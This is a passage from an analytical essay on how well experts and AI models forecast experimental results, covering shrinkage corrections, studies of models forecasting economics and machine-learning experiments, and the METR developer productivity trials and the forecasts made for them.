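Another proposed explanation is that forecasters picture a person who receives the whole treatment. If only half of the treatment group takes it up, and it does nothing for the rest, the average effect is half the effect on those who do. Ahrenshop and colleagues tested this explanation by asking a random half of their forecasters to predict compliance before predicting the effects, as a reminder that many households would not take part. The reminder did not lower the effect forecasts, which were about 0.01 SD higher, a difference that chance could explain. These forecasters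 already expected fewer than half of the households to answer the phone, and still overestimated the effects of the calls.

Bowen suggests more broadly that people concentrate on the treatment and forget everything else that affects behaviour. One gym treatment told customers that they were "gritty", but their work schedules, their moods and the weather also affected how often they went over the next four weeks. This could explain some errors unrelated to hope. In the keyboard experiment, paying people two weeks later lowered scores by 25 points. The economists expected a much larger drop, though they presumably didn't want delays to matter. But the same economists underestimated the effects of most of the cash bonuses, which were just as prominent in the descriptions they read.

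A third possible explanation is that experts overestimate effects because they have a stake in their field and want its treatments to work. This explanation has the weakest evidence, mainly the Pakistani compliance forecasts, and other results count against it. People who run many nudge trials have the most invested in nudges, yet they overestimated the least. Laypeople, who have no career at stake, were as wrong about the free rides as the behavioural scientists were.

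Some of the apparent optimism may come from the survey's answer format. DellaVigna and colleagues varied how they asked for forecasts, and people who answered on a slider gave higher forecasts when its range was wider.

### Correcting a known bias

DellaVigna and Vivalt reply that overestimation is a problem only for people who use raw forecasts, since someone who knows how far earlier forecasts were off can adjust new ones. Forecasters may not manage this by themselves. In *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*, 148 cancer specialists made 1,217 forecasts of whether trials would achieve their main goal. A randomly chosen group first practised on five completed trials and learned how accurate they had been. This did not improve their later forecasts, though five trials is very little practice.

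An analyst can make the correction instead, by shrinkage. Let *f* be a new forecast, *m* the average of earlier forecasts and *μ* the average of the corresponding results. Then

corrected forecast = *μ* + *b*(*f* − *m*)

where *b* is the slope of results on forecasts in the earlier studies. If each forecast equals the true effect plus a constant excess and a random error, then

*b* = *τ*² / (*τ*² + *s*²)

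where *τ*² is the variance of the true effects and *s*² is the variance of the random errors. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on improving the prompts given to AI models, uses the same factor to correct noisy test results. When the errors are small, *b* is close to 1 and the forecast keeps most of its distance from the average. When they are large, *b* is close to 0 and nearly every forecast becomes *μ*. For forecasts by recent AI models, Vivalt reports slopes of 0.86 to 0.90, so those need little shrinkage.

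Suppose earlier forecasts averaged 0.20 SD, the results averaged 0.10 SD, and *τ* and *s* are both 0.10 SD, so *b* is 0.5. A new forecast of 0.40 SD becomes 0.10 + 0.5 × (0.40 − 0.20) = 0.20 SD, and a forecast of 0.10 SD becomes 0.05 SD.

| Method | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| Raw forecast | 0.020 |
| Always zero | 0.020 |
| Always the average result, 0.10 SD | 0.010 |
| Corrected forecast | 0.005 |

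In this example, the raw forecasts are no better than predicting zero, so a comparison like Bowen's would make them look worthless. The correction cuts their squared error to a quarter of what it was, which is half the error from always predicting the true average effect. Forecasts can therefore contain information even when they are less accurate than a prediction of no effect.

DellaVigna and Vivalt build what they call optimal forecasts by combining shrinkage with extra weight for forecasters who have a good record, since people who forecast one study accurately tend to do well on others. Weighting by confidence would make the forecasts less accurate, because the more confident forecasters on their platform were less accurate.

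If forecasters are unbiased and their errors are independent, the best weights for averaging their forecasts are inversely proportional to their error variances, so even a much worse forecaster gets some weight. With two forecasters whose error SDs are 0.10 and 0.20, the better one gets 80% of the weight and the other gets 20%. The expected squared error is then 0.008, compared with 0.0125 for a simple average and 0.010 for the better forecaster alone.

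### When a correction fails

Correcting forecasts for past errors assumes that the next forecasts will be wrong in the same way. In the nudge-unit trials, the average result was 0.32 times the average forecast. Multiplying the flu forecasts by 0.32 would have lowered them from 4.5 to about 1.5 extra vaccinations per 100 people, much closer to the actual 2.1. The same multiplier would have lowered the gym forecasts from 2.5 to 0.8 extra visits a week, still nearly five times the actual effect. In the keyboard experiment, the economists expected the 80-cent bonus to add 486 points, and it added 667. Their forecast was already too low, and the multiplier would have lowered it further, to about 157.

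The multiplier from the nudge trials probably applies to the flu messages because both involve light interventions that have small effects on whether people do something once. Paying people to do a dull task is a different kind of treatment, and it had a large effect. An analyst therefore has to predict which earlier studies are similar enough to learn from.

The right amount of shrinkage also depends on how many people contribute to the forecast. In the example above, *b* was 0.5 for one forecaster. If the forecasters' random errors were independent, an average of five would have an error variance of 0.002 instead of 0.010, and *b* would rise to 0.83. Applying 0.5 to the group's average would therefore shrink it far too much. Real forecasters share some of their errors, so the right figure would be between 0.5 and 0.83.

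Zhang (2026), in *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation*, analyses a similar problem for companies that want to use old experiments to improve the estimate from a new one. The old experiments tested different interventions, so their results may give a biased estimate for the new intervention. The best method depends on the average bias and how much the bias varies between experiments. One of Zhang's methods uses the old data only if a statistical test indicates that the bias is low. Analysts could similarly fit a correction to forecasts from some studies and use it only if it also improves the forecasts for others.

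Even a well-tested correction of this kind cannot fix a wrong ranking, because the forecasts stay in their original order as long as *b* is positive and the same for every treatment. The corrected forecasts would still have ranked the free rides above the plain reminder. Shrinkage also doesn't help much when forecasters expect no effect and there is a large one. In the lost-wallet study, economists expected the return rate to be 3 percentage points lower for wallets with $94 than for empty ones, but it was 27 points higher. Shrinking their forecast to zero would still have left an error of 27 points.

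## The view that AI models can now forecast experiments

Correcting forecasts for past errors requires a record of scored forecasts. Human forecasters build that record slowly because researchers have to recruit them for every study. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can answer hundreds of questions about a planned trial on request. Supporters of using these models argue that the answers are also accurate, even about the size of effects. The best evidence for this comes from Vivalt, who had models forecast the results of recent economics papers from the studies' registered descriptions.

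### From registrations to forecasts

Vivalt searched the American Economic Association's registry of trials and the Open Science Framework, a more general registry, for studies whose results first became public in 2026. Thirty-nine papers had detailed enough descriptions, and 37 of them used some form of randomization. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 wrote forecasting questions from each description, and GPT-6 Astra reviewed them. Neither model had access to the finished papers. One question was by how many percentage points a set of pricing schemes would change the probability that a shop visitor bought something.

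This produced 14,103 questions, but most had no clear match among the papers' reported results. A separate step extracted the results and paired 5,307 of them with questions. Of those pairs, 3,171 could be expressed in standard deviations. Most of the pairs removed after that were removed because the result didn't clearly answer the question. That left 1,459 questions from 36 papers, about a tenth of the original number.

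Six models then made forecasts without web access or other tools. They received the study's description and the questions, and gave an average forecast and a range for each question. Vivalt scored each model only on papers released after its knowledge cut-off, the date when its training data end. GPT-6 Astra's cut-off is April 30, 2026, which leaves 862 questions from 21 papers.

Astra's median absolute error was 0.053 SD. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting zero and 0.035 for predicting the average result of the other papers. Its slope was 0.86, close to the ideal of 1. The 80% intervals of Astra and four of the other models contained 74.7% to 82.9% of the results, depending on the model. Errors tended to be larger where the intervals were wider.

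The median error makes Astra look more reliable than the MSE does. Its MSE of 0.021 corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 0.15 SD, nearly three times the median error, because a few papers had much larger errors than the rest. Astra's MSE is 47% lower than that of always predicting zero when each paper has equal weight, as in Vivalt's analysis, and 36% lower when each question has equal weight.

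Asking Astra the same questions again and averaging the answers would not improve its forecasts much. A second run gave forecasts that correlated at 0.99 with the first and had almost the same MSE. Averaging helps a group of experts because their errors differ and partly cancel out. Repeated forecasts from one model barely differ, so averaging them leaves nearly all of the error.

### Leaked results

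Models could seem to forecast well because their training data already contained the results, a problem known as leakage. A paper's release date does not rule out leakage, since researchers often present findings earlier. Vivalt therefore searched for earlier disclosures and excluded any paper with one. These disclosures included seminar abstracts, presentation slides and a programme report. The models also had to report any results they recalled. They reported none for the 39 included papers, but did report some for papers that Vivalt had excluded.

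Older models' scores are better evidence against leakage, because those models' training data ended long before the papers came out. The table shows the scores of all six models on the 21 papers released from May 2026 onward.

| Forecaster | Latest reported cut-off | MSE |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 0.030 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | August 2025 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.023 |
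| Claude Opus 4.8 | January 2026 | 0.023 |
| Claude Fable 5 | January 2026 | 0.024 |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | 0.021 |
| Always zero | – | 0.040 |
| Average of the other papers | – | 0.035 |

Opus 4.6 did almost as well as Astra, although its training data ended at least eight months before any of the papers appeared. Even GPT-5.1, with a gap of a year and a half, clearly beat a forecast of zero. Leaked results could explain some of Astra's small lead, but not most of its accuracy.

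The study descriptions could also help the models, because some include pilot results. The plan for a study of racial discrimination in nursing home admissions, for example, gave pilot differences of 15, 11 and 20 percentage points for three outcomes. That study and one other with pilot results supplied 594 of Astra's 862 questions. A human forecaster could legitimately use the same pilots, but they make the task easier. When Vivalt removed every paper with pilot findings, 251 questions from 18 papers remained. Astra's MSE rose to 0.023 and the MSE from always predicting zero rose to 0.044, so the ratio between them hardly changed.

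Researchers also revised some plans late. The plan for a trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor, dates from May 2026 and contained tables filled in with data from the study. Vivalt removed these tables before giving the plan to any model, and acknowledges that researchers may have revised other plans in light of their results.

### Selection and the missing human forecasts

The 1,459 questions are probably easier than the ones a funder would ask. Vivalt favoured studies with detailed descriptions, and the models tended to do better when the description was longer. A funder often has only a two-page proposal. The questions also had to match a reported result, and authors may be less likely to report outcomes that were strange or badly measured. The 862 questions come from only 21 papers, and errors on questions from the same paper are likely to be similar, so they provide less evidence than 862 independent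 questions would.

The larger limitation is that no people forecast the same questions, so the study shows that models beat two simple rules, but not that they beat experts. Error figures from other studies can't replace that comparison. Forecasters of the Pakistani telephone campaign were off by 0.07 SD on average, and Astra by 0.098 SD, but the campaign's effects were all close to zero, which makes small errors easier to achieve.

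Vivalt compares the models with the meta-analyses of older development studies. The meta-analyses had an MSE of 0.095, compared with 0.021 for Astra. Much of the difference arises because the older studies found larger effects. After Vivalt rescaled them to match the papers in Astra's sample, the MSE of the meta-analyses fell to 0.035. The remaining difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.12).

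### Comparisons with people

Other studies did collect human forecasts. The largest, which the psychologist Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, covers 70 survey experiments with nearly 120,000 American participants and 469 effects. The researchers had GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, simulate how people with various backgrounds would answer under each condition, and took the difference between conditions as the forecast. These forecasts correlated with the real effects about as well as the average of human forecasts did. The correlation remained high for studies that were not yet public at GPT-4's training cut-off. It was lower in a separate set of 15 megastudies, but GPT-4 was still comparable to experts.

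Like people, GPT-4 overestimated effects. Its predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones, as the economist Steve Bickley points out in a commentary on the study. It could therefore help to choose between messages, but not to decide whether the best one was worth sending. The slope of 0.86 in Vivalt's study suggests that newer models overestimate much less. However, the two studies asked different questions and obtained forecasts differently, which may explain part of the improvement.

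Bickley also reports that combining GPT-4's forecasts with human ones was more accurate than using either alone, as one would expect if people and models make partly different errors. If both have the same MSE and their errors have a correlation of *ρ*, averaging their forecasts multiplies the MSE by (1 + *ρ*)/2. With a correlation of 0.5, the MSE falls by a quarter. Averaging would not remove an overestimate that people and models share.

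A smaller study also found that GPT-4 predicted results about as well as experts. *Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 with 119 human experts on a large experiment about emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the results, compared with 0.87 for the experts' average forecasts and 0.07 for forecasts by GPT-3.5, the previous model. The comparison covers only one experiment, but it shows how quickly this ability appeared. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) reported that models outperformed experts in another field.

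Models have done worse on experiments in the natural sciences. For *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote 405 questions about studies in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. Fifteen models answered between 14% and 26% of them correctly, and human experts about 20%. Two fifths of the questions were multiple choice with three or four options, so someone who guessed on those and got everything else wrong would have scored 10% to 13%.

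The human experts were much better than the models at recognising which questions they could answer. They were right about 5% of the time on questions they thought only an experiment could settle, and about 80% of the time on those they thought highly predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time however predictable they rated the result. A laboratory could therefore have acted on the experts' most confident predictions, but these can have covered at most a quarter of the questions, because the experts were right about 20% of the time overall.

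This seems to conflict with the finding that models' intervals are wider where their errors are larger. One possible reason is that a range for an effect size is easier to get right than a 1-to-5 rating of an experiment's predictability. Another is that the models have improved. The newest models Sehwag and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, came out in late 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to what models can do at the end of 2026.

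### Predicting machine-learning research

Machine-learning experiments are a natural subject for these forecasts because AI systems increasingly run them, and choosing the right ones saves computing time. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of competing ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for bypassing a chatbot's safeguards. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs to predict which idea had done better on most of the paper's benchmarks, and gave it a tool for finding earlier papers. On 1,585 newer pairs, it was right 77% of the time.

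Wen and colleagues also asked 25 researchers to judge 45 of the pairs, with five judging each pair. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), no better than a coin toss, and the trained model was right on 29 (64.4%). The difference of seven pairs could be due to chance, although Wen and colleagues call it a large margin. Choosing the best expert on each topic after the fact gave 60%. The model's result on unpublished projects is stronger evidence, because their results were not available to it. It was right 63.6% of the time, although that test had only 35 ideas.

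Wen and colleagues asked about each pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted the answer as wrong if it changed. Without the extra training, GPT-4.1 was right 52% of the time, which they treat as guessing. A model that guessed at random each time would be right in both orders only 25% of the time, so GPT-4.1 may have had some skill. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) applies the same approach to pairs from public leaderboards, using much smaller models.

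*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict actual scores rather than only pick a winner. Models first proposed changes to programs for eight machine-learning tasks. Half the changes were meant to improve the program's score and half to worsen it. Five models then predicted the new score from the original score, the proposed change and the changed code. Across 269 changes, Claude Opus 5.5 did best, predicting the direction of the change in score correctly for 82% of them. Its forecasts had a squared correlation (R²) of 0.49 with the results. GPT-6 Astra reached 76% and 0.38. The study didn't ask human engineers to make the same predictions.

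Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate the size of large changes, because the slope of forecasts on results was below 1 (0.61 for Opus 5.5). That slope can be misleading, as in the keyboard experiment. Dividing the squared correlation, 0.49, by 0.61 gives a slope of results on forecasts of about 0.80 for Opus 5.5, and the figure for Astra is about 0.68. By that measure, the models exaggerated the differences between ideas, so someone using their forecasts should shrink the predicted differences rather than enlarge them.

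Even imperfect forecasts can save a lot of computing. Bansal and colleagues estimate that choosing the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest would achieve about 70% of the gain from the best idea, if forecasts and results follow a normal distribution. Researchers often train several versions of a model with different settings and stop the ones that fall behind. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tests whether forecasts can improve that choice. In two comparisons, forecasts by GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, identified versions that ended up very close to the best, using 33.5% and 42.6% less training budget than continuing the current leaders. The forecasts helped in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, but not in later stages.

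### Ordinary event questions

The case for AI forecasters also draws on questions about elections, prices and other events, where people and AI systems compete directly. As of the end of 2026, the best AI systems are roughly level with skilled human forecasters. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people chosen for their record of accurate forecasts, regardless of subject. One system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction platforms.

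However, the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, and the Forecasting Research Institute extrapolates from them to compare people with newer systems on different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts. It also suggests that AI systems may copy prediction-market prices, since an older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but both objections are reasonable.

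A more recent contest avoids the problem of old human forecasts. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares AI systems with ten professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus. The professionals beat a team of the ten best systems by only 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out chance. A year earlier they had led by 20 points. Four of the professionals still beat every individual system, and a team of all 274 systems trailed the professionals by about 12 points. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August. De Neufville works with a company that enters an agent in that contest.

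These results are only indirect evidence about experiments. The best event forecasters search for news and revise their forecasts as it arrives, but a trial usually produces no news until its results are published. A forecaster of trials also has to judge how much a treatment changes people's behaviour, and few event questions test that. Still, Vivalt's models made their forecasts without a search engine, and systems that could look up similar trials, but not the results of the trial being forecast, might do better.

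### AI uplift trials

Of the 21 papers in Vivalt's sample that were used to score Astra, at least five are uplift trials, which test the effect of giving people an AI system. Patent drafters got an AI assistant, novices got language models, pupils got AI tutors in two trials, and people in another study held personal conversations with an AI. These five papers account for 76 of the 862 questions. Vivalt plots the models' errors for each paper but gives no combined figure for the AI trials, and the overall average is weak evidence of accuracy on them. Even if Astra's MSE on the five papers were 0.08, four times its overall average, very accurate forecasts for the other 16 could produce the same average.

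These five trials were also easier to predict, in one respect, than a trial of the latest AI would be. Researchers registered them between April 2024 and January 2026, so Astra's training data probably covered the AI systems involved, or similar ones. A trial that starts in December 2026 may use a system released after Astra's cut-off, and Astra would then have to estimate how capable the system is as well as how much it helps. If Astra treated the new system as similar to those in its training data, it would probably underestimate the benefit. But it might overestimate the benefit if published trials overstate how much older systems help.

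The existing data could show how much this matters. GPT-5.1 forecast the same questions as Astra, and its training data end in September 2024, well before researchers registered four of the five trials. If unfamiliar AI systems are a serious problem, GPT-5.1 should trail Astra by more on those four papers than on the papers unrelated to AI, though four papers would give only a rough answer.

Researchers could also give the forecasting model a description of the new system, with the system's benchmark scores and examples of its work. In Sehwag and colleagues' tests, background information chosen by experts raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, but background that the models wrote for themselves usually lowered it. The description should therefore come from people who have used the system.

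A forecasting model may also favour the AI in the trial when both come from the same company. Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models were more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models' ideas. That is mildly reassuring, but predicting the effect of a code change is quite different from a model predicting how much its own help benefits a person.

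## Forecasts of AI productivity trials with software developers

METR's study of experienced programmers in early 2025 has an unusually full record of human forecasts for an uplift trial. Eighty-eight outside experts predicted its result, and the programmers made predictions for every task. The trial had only one treatment, so the forecasts show whether experts could predict the size of an effect, but not whether they could rank treatments.

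### The trial of early 2025

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. Developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without, at about two hours each. When they could use AI, they mainly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

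Tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer on average, partly because that group had slightly longer tasks by chance. Becker and colleagues corrected for this using the developers' estimates of how long each task would take without AI, which left an increase of 19%, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers reported the times themselves, but using the length of their screen recordings instead gave almost the same result.

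The slowdown result is dated because AI companies have since released several generations of better models. The forecasts are still worth scoring because the experts were predicting the effect of early-2025 tools.

### What the outside experts predicted

The experts were 34 economists, mostly academics and PhD students, and 54 machine-learning specialists from universities and leading AI companies. They made their forecasts while the trial was still running. They had a description of the design, a table with the size and age of each project, and a primer on AI coding tools. They also learned that 94% of the developers had used chatbots in their work but only 25% had used Cursor, the main tool in the trial (the final figure was 44%). They expected large gains even though they thought most of the developers were new to Cursor.

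The description called the developers experienced but gave no figure for how long they had worked on their projects. The omission may have mattered, because Becker and colleagues found moderate evidence that AI slowed developers down more on the kinds of tasks they knew best.

| Estimate | Change in completion time | Measured time divided by estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 1.95 |
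| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 1.92 |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 1.57 |
| Developers' recollection | −20% | 1.49 |
| No change | 0% | 1.19 |
| Trial result | +19% | – |

The experts' forecasts were off by a factor of about two. The economists expected tasks to take 0.61 times as long with AI as without it, but the tasks took 1.19 times as long. On a log scale, the squared error of the economists' average forecast is about 15 times that of a forecast of no change.

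The experts disagreed widely, but nearly all of them erred in the same direction, so averaging their forecasts could not help much. The middle half of the machine-learning experts' forecasts ranged from 20% to 56% less time. The most optimistic of these experts predicted 89% less, and none predicted a slowdown. At least one economist did, but that forecast, 82% more time, was also further from the result than a forecast of no change. Shrinking the average forecast towards zero would have reduced the error, but the forecast would still not have been a slowdown.

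The experts had some financial incentive to be accurate. They predicted the average time without AI divided by the average time with it, and the correct answer was 0.84. The maximum payment was $50 for most of them and $100 for about a third, and it fell in proportion to the squared error until it reached zero. An expert with a $50 maximum who answered 1.6, the economists' median, would have earned about $21. More than a quarter of each group gave answers above 1.84, which earned nothing. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that the floor at zero makes the rule imperfect, because it can reward people for reporting something other than their true belief.

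The experts also had good reasons to expect a speedup. Becker and colleagues list six earlier studies of AI coding tools, which reported improvements of 21% to 65% in speed or output. The experts' average forecasts fall within that range. But three of those studies used artificial tasks, and the other three measured output such as lines of code, which can increase even when developers don't get more work done.

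The developers' own estimates suggest that they couldn't tell when AI was slowing them down. A forecaster who assumed that they could tell could reasonably have treated no change in speed as the worst case, since developers who had permission to use AI were free not to use it.

### What the developers predicted and what they recalled

The developers' figure of 24% comes from adding up their estimates for individual tasks, not from a direct prediction of the trial's result. These estimates averaged about 112 minutes without AI and 85 minutes with it. The developers knew the code and their own working habits, and came closer than the experts did. Unlike the experts, they were not paid for accuracy.

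Unlike the outside experts' forecasts, a participant's forecast can also affect the result. A developer who expects AI to help may use it on tasks where it wastes time. Becker and colleagues list this optimism among five likely causes of the slowdown.

The 20% figure is a recollection, given after the study when each developer estimated how much AI had changed their completion times. No developer did the same task with and without AI, so each had to imagine how long the work would have taken under the other condition. Recollections should not count towards anyone's forecasting record, but they affect forecasts because people learn about AI tools partly from their own use and from other users' reports. The developers' estimate moved only from 24% to 20% after weeks of work with and without AI. Their experience therefore gave them poor feedback about AI's effect on their speed, and an expert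 who relied on such experience would also have expected a speedup.

Other research finds that people's impressions of AI tools are too favourable. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of 45 papers and reports on AI coding assistants, concludes that perceived effects on productivity are more positive than objectively measured ones. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) describes a study of 252 physicians who used AI to draft their notes. About 87% thought they were spending less time on documentation, but they were no more likely than the others to have saved time.

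### Choosing the right tasks for AI

The developers were much better at predicting how long a task would take than how AI would change that time. Their forecasts had a correlation of 0.64 with actual times on tasks where they could use AI and 0.59 on tasks where they could not. These correlations mostly show that developers can tell a long task from a short one.

The developers also had some idea of where AI would help more. Becker and colleagues divided the tasks into three groups by the percentage of time developers expected AI to save. AI did not slow developers down in the top group, where they expected to save at least a third of their time. It slowed them down in the middle group, and more so in the bottom one. A developer who had used AI only on tasks in the top group might have avoided the slowdown, but would have gained little or no time. The researchers warn that their sample is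 too small for firm conclusions about groups of tasks.

A reanalysis of METR's later trial also supports this. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 12% speedup on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The evidence is weak because TFD chose the one-hour cut-off after trying several approaches, preferred one that gave a larger difference, and reported no margin of error. The cut-off also favours long tasks. A ten-hour task meets it with an expected saving of only 10%, while a one-hour task that AI was expected to cut to 15 minutes does not.

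Developers may therefore have the same mix of skills as the forecasters of nudges and incentives, with better ranking accuracy than level accuracy.

### The follow-up trial

METR (2026) reports on a second trial, which began in August 2025 and used newer AI tools. It included more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

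METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of the developers surveyed said they had kept some tasks out of the trial to avoid doing them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. The missing developers and tasks are likely to be those that benefit most from AI, so the trial probably underestimates the speedup.

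This bias can be large. Suppose a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI would cut the time by 10% on half of them and by 50% on the other half, for an average of 30%. If the developer withholds four fifths of the second group, even a perfectly randomized trial on the remaining tasks would find a cut of only about 17%.

The comparison between tasks done with and without AI stays fair if developers withhold a task before randomization, but not if they abandon one afterwards. In the second trial, some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned without AI, and one finished none of them. If developers mostly abandon slow tasks, the no-AI group looks faster than it really is. This was less of a problem in the first trial, where developers failed to finish seven tasks assigned without AI and six with AI allowed. The slowdown was 21% among developers who finished all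 their tasks.

Some developers in the second trial also ran several AI agents at once or did other work while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long each task took.

Nobody knows how much larger the speedup would have been with the missing tasks and developers included. TFD estimated a speedup of 20% by assuming that half of all tasks and developers were missing and that these resembled the cases with the largest observed speedups. Half may be too high, because METR's figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld any tasks, not the share of tasks withheld, and METR thinks that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks. But the missing tasks could have had larger speedups than any in the data, which would make 20% too low.

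### Judging the original forecasts again

The second trial suggests that the experts' forecasts may have been premature, but it does not change their score, because they were predicting the effect of the tools that developers used from February to June 2025. For the returning developers, completion times with AI went from 19% longer to 18% shorter, a change of a little over two standard errors if the two results are independent. Better tools are a plausible cause, but the tasks and the pay also changed, and only 10 of the original 16 developers returned. Even in the second trial, the experts' forecasts of 38% and 39% less time are at the optimistic end of the interval for the returning developers and far outside the interval for the new developers.

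The first trial may also have been an unusual case. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates how much the result might change if researchers ran similar trials with other developers and projects. It uses the model

log result = *μ* + *u* + *e*

where *μ* is the average effect across such trials, *u* is how far the true effect in this trial differs from that average, and *e* is sampling error. A single trial can't show how large *u* usually is, so the analysis borrows estimates of its spread from medical and economic trials.

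Depending on the assumptions, the probability that *μ* is a slowdown is between 66% and 79%. Even under the assumptions that give the narrowest range for a repeat trial, tasks could take anywhere from half to 2.4 times as long with AI. The first trial is therefore weak evidence about how AI affected programmers in general, even in early 2025.

This variation makes the experts' error weaker evidence that they forecast poorly. Estimates based on other trials put the typical size of *u* at about 0.25 to 0.39 in log units, and the economists' forecast was off by 0.67. That error is about eight standard errors without *u*, but 1.7 to 2.6 times the typical deviation when *u* is included. However, the experts had a detailed description of this trial, so they could have foreseen some of what made it different. The estimates of *u* also come from other fields, and AI trials may vary more or less.

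### Surveys and a fixed task

Surveys avoid the problem of developers who refuse to work without AI, but they measure what people believe about their productivity. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers how AI had changed their work. The median answer was that they worked three times as fast, which would mean 67% less time per task. When METR asked how much the value of their work had changed, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much, depending on the version of the question. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes it quick to do tasks that people would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive dashboard in an hour that would have taken days by hand, but the dashboard may add little to the project.

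METR is cautious about these answers. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, although the response rate was much higher within its own network. Seven respondents reported at least a tenfold gain in value in two or more answers. METR could inspect public work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial. That knowledge may have made them more accurate, but they may also have given one surprising result too much weight.

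On one of the survey's measures of value, the median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3 times for March 2025, reported 2 times for March 2026 and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027. METR would like to survey the same people again. Comparing their later answers with the prediction would show whether people can predict their own later beliefs about AI, but not whether those beliefs are correct.

A newer experiment gave every participant AI because few people are willing to work without it as controls. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, gave participants eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains an AI model, and randomly assigned them to use one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6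 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

The control arm in this pilot had a strong AI model instead of no AI, so the figure of 1.8 can't be compared with the 19% slowdown. The figure also comes from only one task. It is unclear whether anyone recorded a forecast of the pilot's result. The design would suit forecasting well, because everyone does the same task and researchers could let forecasters try it first, as in the keyboard experiment.

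### How few forecasts there are

The 2025 trial appears to be the only trial with software developers for which outside experts recorded forecasts. METR reports no such forecasts for its follow-up. In its 2026 survey report, METR says it knows of only one study, the 2025 trial, that compared people's own estimates with experimental results for the same people and the same measure.

The closest comparison is an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, another AI coding assistant, in which freelance programmers all built the same simple web server. According to Lobentanzer, those with Copilot were 56% faster, while participants estimated their productivity gain at about 35%. This suggests that people do not always overestimate AI's benefits, although the 95% interval for the 56% figure runs from 21% to 89%, so the apparent underestimate could be due to chance. The 35% is also the participants' own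 estimate, not an outside expert's forecast.

Lobentanzer also counts companies' advertising claims as expectations. For instance, Microsoft advertised that its AI note-taking tool saved an average of five minutes per patient visit, while a trial with 238 physicians found no clear effect on time spent writing notes. The comparison is a useful warning to buyers, but Microsoft was not predicting the trial's result. Its claim also covered more than note-writing, so scoring it as a forecast would count a difference in what was measured as an error.

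AI models have added nothing to this record so far, and most current ones could not be tested fairly on the 2025 trial because their training data probably include its result. Researchers could still test GPT-5.1, whose training data end months before the trial began. The expert record for developer trials currently consists of 88 people's forecasts of a single result. Most of them were misled about this trial, but their shared mistake is only one piece of evidence about how well experts forecast uplift.

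## Forecasts of a laboratory trial with biology novices

Experts also made forecasts for an uplift trial in biology. In the summer of 2025, the nonprofit Active Site tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the result. METR's forecasters had given only a ratio of completion times, but these forecasters predicted the success rate in each arm, so their answers help separate errors about the AI from errors about the difficulty of the work.

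### Eight weeks in the laboratory

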